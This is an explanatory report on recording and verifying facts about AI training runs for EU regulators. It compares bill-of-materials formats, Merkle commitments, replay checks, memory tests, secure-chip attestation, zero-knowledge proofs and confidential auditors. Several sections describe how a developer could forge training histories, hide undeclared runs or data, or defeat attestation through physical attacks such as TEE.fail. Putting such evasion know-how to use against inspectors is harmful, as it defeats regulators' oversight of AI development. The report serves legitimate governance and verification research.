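CycloneDX records a model's lineage well. The worked example in its *AI Models and Model Cards* is a text-to-speech model with links to its base model and training data. The example also covers accuracy, limitations and ethical risks, but has no compute total or hardware log. Developers can extend the format. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) adds custom fields for secure research facilities and includes chip use in its description of the training environment.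 But a regulator's software won't recognise one company's custom fields.

Experiment trackers, which researchers use to log settings and results, are better at recording what happened during a run, but they usually contain little about contracts or other teams' work. Some products now turn such logs into a bill of materials. JFrog's *Understanding ML-BOM in AI Catalog* describes a tool that fills in the compute resources from job logs "when available" and otherwise lets users enter them by hand. A company that uses such a tool should mark the figures entered by hand, since an official will reasonably trust them less than measured ones.

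| Entry | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.7 example | Typical experiment tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and forecasts | No dedicated field | Missing | Missing |
| Hardware log | Partial, through job times | Missing | Often recorded for each run |
| Compute total by stage | Free text only | Missing | Only if the team adds it |
| Data sources and licences | Yes | Sources; licences not shown | Usually just a dataset name |
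| Discarded synthetic data | No dedicated field | Missing | Only if the team adds it |
| Lineage | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Checkpoints | Can list files and hashes | Not shown | Usually |
| Decisions with names | No dedicated field | Missing | Informal notes at best |

Governments have begun to agree on what AI records should contain. In May 2026 the G7 (2026) published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, in work led by the Italian and German cybersecurity agencies. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the guidance has seven groups of elements, including models, datasets and infrastructure, and covers model lineage, training properties and data provenance. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, expects the document to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The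 guidance is meant to improve supply-chain security, so it is unlikely to settle how a company should record a forecast for the AI Office.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) attributes the limited use of these inventories to low awareness, immature tools and incompatible standards. It also notes that common training platforms, such as Google Colab and Amazon's SageMaker, have no built-in tracking of where a model came from, so outsiders have to rely on the developer's word.

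For now, the company behind the example run would do best to use SPDX or CycloneDX for data sources, lineage and file hashes, and to keep the forecasts, chip-hours, discards and decisions in its own ledger. Each ledger entry can include the ID of the dataset or checkpoint it concerns. A spreadsheet would be enough, as long as the company saves every version and engineers fill it in during the run.

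## Proving facts about a training run without showing the data or the weights

A training-run record is only the developer's own account. Before answering the AI Office, a company could lower an old forecast or delete the line for discarded synthetic data, and an ordinary spreadsheet might show no trace. The company could remove doubts by handing over its data, checkpoints and logs, but few developers would risk that. Researchers have developed several ways to check parts of a record without revealing the secrets in it. All of them leave gaps, and a human auditor is still better at checking some facts.

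### Fixing the data with a Merkle tree

The tool that needs the fewest resources is a commitment. The company hashes a file and gives the hash, typically 32 bytes long, to someone outside its control. If the company later produces a file with the same hash, the outsider knows that the file has not changed.

A Merkle tree combines the hashes of many files into a single hash. Suppose the example run's training data fill a million files. The company hashes each file, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, remains. That takes 20 rounds, because 2^20 is just over a million. The company has to disclose only the root.

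If an official later asks about one file, the company shows that file and the 20 neighbouring hashes on its path to the root. The official recalculates the root and compares it with the deposited one. The 20 hashes total 640 bytes and reveal none of the other files, provided the company mixed a secret random number into each file before hashing it. Otherwise, someone could hash a public web page and look for a match among the 20 hashes.

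Hashing takes very little compute. At about four bytes per token, the run's 13 trillion pre-training tokens come to 52 terabytes, which one processor core could hash in about 14 hours at a gigabyte per second.

However, the root doesn't prove that the company trained on these files, or that the tree includes every file it trained on. A company that trained on pirated books could leave them out of the tree. It could also deposit roots for several versions of the dataset and later reveal whichever version is most convenient, so whoever receives the roots should accept only one per run.

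The company can also use a tree to show that a file is missing from the committed set. If it sorts the hashes by value, it can reveal two adjacent ones and show that the missing file's hash would have fallen between them. This simple version doesn't work with the secret random numbers, so the company has to give up some privacy to use it. It also doesn't detect a copy of the file with even one character changed, because that copy has a completely different hash.

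### Rerunning random parts of the training

A developer can show that it trained on the committed files by letting an inspector repeat parts of the training. The developer saves checkpoints during the run and commits to them, along with the settings and the order of the data. After the developer has committed, the inspector chooses intervals between checkpoints at random. For each interval, the inspector loads the first checkpoint, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

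If 1 per cent of the intervals are false, a single check has a 99 per cent chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent, so the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false interval. If only 0.1 per cent of the intervals are false, the inspector's chance with 300 checks falls to about 26 per cent.

The example run's record is too coarse for spot checks. The company kept 100 checkpoints, and if one interval between them were false, the inspector would have to rerun 95 intervals to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If the company had saved a checkpoint every 50 steps, there would be 10,000 intervals, and rerunning 300 would take the original cluster about 20 hours. But each checkpoint would take up about 1.4 terabytes, including the extra values needed to resume training, so the company would have to store about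 14 petabytes.

#### Proof-of-learning and the attacks on it

An inspector's result may not match the developer's exactly, because chips may add the same numbers in a different order and the rounding errors build up. The inspector therefore has to accept small differences, and a dishonest developer can try to keep the effects of cheating small enough to pass.

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced this kind of check to settle who had trained a model. Its security depended on the claim that faking a training history takes at least as much work as training honestly. Five months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) presented a forgery that took much less work. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) argued that the existing attacks were hard to reproduce or easy to block by changing the check's settings, and described attacks that took less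 work and succeeded across settings. It concluded that nobody could build a provably robust version without a better theory of how deep learning works.

Shavit (2023) explains in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that a regulator has a harder task than someone trying to catch a model thief. The thief wants to avoid the cost of training, but a developer hiding a forbidden run already knows the run's true history and may be willing to spend twice as much to disguise it.

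#### Shavit's inspectors

In Shavit's design, a chip's built-in software copies the part of the model in the chip's memory at random moments, about once every ten days, and records a hash that the owner can't alter. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, collect the hashes and ask the developer for the training history behind each one. Governments also keep a register of chips, so that a developer can't train on machines the inspectors don't know about.

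With a limit of about 10^25 FLOP, an owner of 100,000 chips would face roughly 770 chip inspections a year. These would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end, provided that the run used at least twice the limit. With a limit of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the owner would face about 24,000 inspections a year.

Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could cover the world at the higher limit, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumed ten million chips, a number the industry has probably passed since.

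To protect its secrets, the developer at first submits only hashes of the training history. Both sides then load the real files onto a cluster they trust, which has no outside connection. Programs there repeat parts of the run, check whether it followed the rules and report the result, so the inspectors never see the data or weights.

The design is a proposal, and Shavit lists several unsolved problems. Many chips sold before 2023 lack the necessary security features. The chips used for AI training also run climate models and other work, and no one can reliably tell these jobs from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Most importantly, the method needs a test for forged histories that a determined developer can't beat.

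#### Testing what a model remembers

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a way to test a developer's claims about its training data. They found that a model is unusually good at predicting a piece of text just after training on it, and that the effect then fades. An inspector can therefore check whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the data that the developer says came just before it. This only requires running the model, which takes much less computation than training it.

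The initial weights and the order of the data must both come from a random seed calculated from a hash of the whole dataset. This stops the developer from choosing convenient initial weights or arranging the data to steer the model. If the developer later changes one bit of the data, the required order changes completely and no longer fits the checkpoints.

The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained on about 8.8 billion tokens with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The researchers simulated four kinds of cheating:

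- When they joined the first half of one run to the second half of another, the model's memory of earlier data stopped abruptly at the join.
- When they invented intermediate checkpoints by averaging two real ones, the usual pattern of memory was missing.
- When they skipped part of the declared data, the test noticed even small omissions.
- When they added undeclared data to one interval, the memory test saw nothing, but the weights moved unusually far and a rerun exposed the difference.

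The new tests use about 1.3 per cent as much compute as the original training, not counting reruns. For the example run's pre-training, that would be about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP.

The main limitation, as the last experiment shows, is that an inspector can't test for text that nobody has declared. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could add a modest amount of data to a few intervals without detection, so their method can't yet find copyright violations. The inspector also sees the data, code and weights, unless the test takes place on a cluster like the one in Shavit's proposal.

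The defence against forged data orders doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model generates the data for that stage during training. In the example run, reinforcement learning pushed the total compute over the EU threshold, so the method is weakest on the stage an official would most want to check.

#### Replay in 2026

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) design a replay system for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune an open model. They first measure how much honest runs differ across ten types of graphics processor (GPU). The inspector then compares gradients (the directions in which training pushes the parameters) instead of the parameters, and treats any gradient outside the honest range as cheating.

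The system caught every attack tried against it, including one designed by an attacker who knew the rules. Three earlier methods, including proof-of-learning and the memory test, each failed at least once under that attack. Checking added 14.3 per cent to the computation, excluding the initial measurements. The system also allowed intervals of 2,000 steps, which greatly reduces the storage needed.

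*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) controlled rounding differences so that a rerun could match the original run much more closely. Su and colleagues report that their extra computation is less than a quarter of what exact replay requires.

They also measured false alarms and found that honest intervals failed 0.055 per cent of the time on average, across changes of data, settings and inspecting hardware. At this rate, an honest developer would have about a 15 per cent chance of failing at least one of 300 checks, so a single failed check should lead to another rerun rather than a fine.

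The system has important limits for a regulator. It doesn't keep data private in a dispute, it needs an honest majority on the checking committee, and it doesn't address attacks on the optimiser, the part of the training software that adjusts the parameters. *OVIG* deals with post-training, so its results may not carry over to a long pre-training run on thousands of chips.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to check a training run without revealing the data or the weights. It divides training into small blocks, each covering some of the model's layers for some of the steps. A secure processor loads one block, checks its hashes against the record, repeats the calculation and reports only a pass or a fail. An outsider can rely on that result without seeing the weights, but has to trust the processor.

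### Signed statements from secure chips

Hardware can also provide evidence about a run while it is happening. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor designed to stop the machine's owner from reading or altering what is inside. When a program starts there, the chip hashes it and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the chip. An outsider can check this signed statement, called an attestation, against the manufacturer's certificates.

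*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes a chain of five certificates linking each Nvidia GPU to the company's root certificate. The chip derives its signing key from a secret fixed in the hardware and from measurements of its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. If the firmware changes, the key no longer matches.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended this to the facts in a training record. Its software runs in a sealed virtual machine with an Nvidia H100 and hashes each piece of data as the model reads it. When training ends, the processor signs a statement containing hashes of the dataset, model design, settings and finished model. An official learns that these inputs produced this model, but not what the inputs contain.

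The training test used GPT-2, and the fine-tuning tests used models with up to 8 billion parameters. The measurements added less than 11 per cent overhead to common operations. Two data-processing tasks took 60 and 74 per cent longer when the software had to hash every record separately.

The sealed mode slows training. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a slowdown of 10 to 13 per cent when training on eight B200 chips, all of it from encrypting the traffic between the chips. At that rate, the example run's 28 days of pre-training would take three or four days longer. But both authors work for the company Confidential.ai, and they tested a single server. The example run needed about a thousand servers, and traffic between servers could make the slowdown worse.

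#### What an official has to trust

Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the chip's design, the manufacturer's keys and the program inside the sealed area. They also have to assume that nobody has tampered with the machine, even though the developer has sole access to it for months.

SecurityWeek reports that in the TEE.fail attack, researchers placed a device between a computer's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. These included attestation keys that an attacker could use to undermine Nvidia's protection and run AI workloads outside the sealed area. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their security claims. This exclusion is reasonable for a customer worried about a remote hacker, but much less so for a regulator who suspects the data centre's owner, who has physical access to the machines.

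There is also a gap in the evidence about the links between chips, which a large training run depends on. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a customer using several of Nvidia's Blackwell chips can't yet get signed evidence about the software that manages these links or how it routes traffic between the chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that it would take one to four years before sealed hardware could prove that the model a developer released was the same one it had trained and tested. It also left open whether existing chips could be made secure enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal for a separate guard processor that tracks compute and permanently destroys its secrets if someone opens the case. Developers would need new hardware to use it.

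#### Accounting for every chip

An attestation covers only work that the developer runs in the sealed mode. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) therefore separates checking declared work from checking that there was no undeclared work. The second is much harder because the inspector has to know about every chip.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests "compute accounting", in which a developer shows it has trained nothing above a threshold by providing signed receipts for all the jobs in its data centres. The receipts must add up to the centres' whole capacity and show that no group of jobs belonged to a forbidden run.

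The accounts need to be in chip-hours as well as FLOP. At peak speed, the example run's cluster could have performed 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 28 days, but pre-training used only 7.7 × 10^24. The difference is larger than the EU threshold, although the chips were busy the whole time. An inspector who only compared the FLOP used with peak capacity would see what looked like enough unused compute to train another systemic-risk model.

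### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Unlike an attestation, it doesn't depend on a chip maker's honesty. In principle, a developer could prove that a committed model came from a committed dataset by a stated method, and an official could check the proof on a laptop.

First, the developer cryptographically commits to the data, the weights and all the intermediate results. It then rewrites the training calculation as a huge set of equations in whole numbers and answers random challenges about them. A developer that altered any step would almost certainly fail a challenge, and an official can check the answers without seeing the numbers behind them.

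Developers can prove facts about small pieces of training without showing the data or the weights. *zkDL* (2023) took less than a second to prove one update of a network with 10 million parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proved training steps for a model with 13 billion parameters, which appears to be the largest for which anyone has done so. It used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones.

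| System | What the developer proves | Size of model | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* (2023) | One training update | 10 million parameters | Under 1 second |
| *zkLoRA* (2025) | One fine-tuning step on a single example | 3 to 13 billion | 122–249 seconds, plus 156–554 for the commitments |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) | One fine-tuning step, with the source of the data | Not stated | 17–31 seconds |
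| *zkLLMPoT* (2026) | The finished model's score on chosen text | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41–131 seconds for the parts measured |

Checking a proof is easier than producing one. An official would need less than four seconds to check one of the steps that Liao and colleagues proved. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines the proofs of many steps into a single proof of about 4 megabytes, which takes less than a fifth of a second to check.

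Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, put the computation needed to prove a fine-tuning step at about a thousand times that of the step itself. If the same ratio held for pre-training, the example run's cluster would need about 77 years to prove 28 days of work. Proving a leading run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 64 times as much computation as proving the example run.

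The 77-year estimate is probably too low. In LoRA the large base model never changes, so the developer can commit to it once, but in pre-training every step changes all 100 billion parameters. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) also point out that the work of proving training step by step grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the example run had 500,000.

Better hardware will help, though it is hard to say how much. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 representative accelerators for these proofs and found that researchers had tested only three on AI models. Proofs of a model's answers are advancing faster than proofs of training. The same review cites a company that proved the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second.

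#### Proving a score instead of the training

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the work of proving every training step by testing the finished model instead. The developer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts it. Because the auditor chooses the text after the commitment, the developer can't prepare the model for the test. The proof takes the same amount of work however long the training took.

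A model's test scores could support a claim about its abilities or safety, but they don't show how much compute was used to train it. They are also weak evidence about its training data. If the model predicts the text of a novel unusually well, the novel may have been in the training data, but an ordinary score doesn't show that it was absent.

#### What a full proof would leave out

Even a proof of the whole run would only show that the developer followed the stated method on the committed files. It wouldn't show that the developer had obtained the files lawfully, described them correctly or counted the synthetic samples it threw away. It also wouldn't rule out a second, secret run.

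These proofs might not protect all the developer's secrets. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that they generally make the training procedure public, because the person checking the proof has to know which calculation it covers. The data and weights stay hidden, but a developer may value its training procedure just as much.

### An auditor with a duty of secrecy

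The low-technology option is for the developer and the authority to agree on a trusted auditor. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement, reads the records on the developer's premises and tells the authority only whether the figures are right. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests a similar approach for checking training data, using outside verifiers who are legally required to keep secrets.

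An auditor can use evidence that no cryptographic method covers. For the example run, the auditor could compare the hardware log with cloud invoices and electricity bills, ask the head of reinforcement learning when the longer run became likely, and read the messages from that week. An auditor can also notice that a team is missing from the record. An audit needs no special chips and works for runs that have already finished.

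The arrangement depends heavily on the auditor. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to avoid conclusions the developer would dislike. Few people understand both large training systems and auditing, and those who do may later work for a competitor, where they would still know the developer's training method even if they had signed a promise not to disclose it. The authority also has to accept the auditor's word in place of the developer's, and it can't repeat the check itself.

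An authority could reduce these problems by choosing the auditor, setting the fee and barring the auditor from working for competitors for a period. It could also combine the audit with commitments. If the company deposits a hash of its record every week, the auditor can confirm that the files on the screen are the ones that existed when the hash was deposited.

### Matching the method to the fact

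Total compute is difficult to prove because some of the work leaves no trace in the model. In the example run, the company threw away 3.5 trillion synthetic tokens and half of the attempts from reinforcement learning. Generating them took 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 11 per cent of the total. An inspector could rerun every training step without finding this compute. Chip-hours would reveal it, so having an auditor check the invoices is better than relying on replay alone.

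Proving that a dataset was not used is harder still. The best available evidence would combine a commitment to all the training data with a replay of training from a random starting point, and perhaps a test of whether the model memorized the disputed text. This would probably expose a dataset that made up a large share of the training, but it could easily miss a few thousand books among 13 trillion tokens.

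Dates are much easier to prove. If an outsider receives a file's hash on 8 January 2027, the file existed by that day. In the EU, a company can buy a qualified electronic timestamp, which courts presume to be accurate. To show that a file isn't older than its stated date, the company can include in it something nobody could have known earlier, such as a random number that the authority published that morning. Weekly timestamps would have protected the example company against an accusation that it had rewritten its January forecast, but they couldn't show that the forecast was honest.

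| Fact | Most practical method now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Auditor compares chip-hours, invoices and logs | Chips that the auditor doesn't know about |
| A file belongs to the declared dataset | Merkle tree | The company may not have trained on it |
| The company trained on the declared data | Replay of random intervals | Small additions; reinforcement learning |
| A dataset is absent | Commitment, replay and memory tests together | Small or edited datasets |
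| Date of a plan or forecast | Timestamped hash | The plan may have been dishonest |
| The tested model is the one on sale | Hash of the weights, with attestation if the model runs on the company's servers | Physical tampering |
| The model's score on chosen text | Zero-knowledge proof, for smaller models | No evidence about training |

A developer doesn't need any of these methods to notify the European Commission. The nearest thing to a request for one is the mention of a secure hash in the EU's Model Documentation Form. It is unclear how much weight the AI Office would give to a replay or an attestation that a company offered in a dispute. A company that relied on such evidence should still expect to produce the underlying records.
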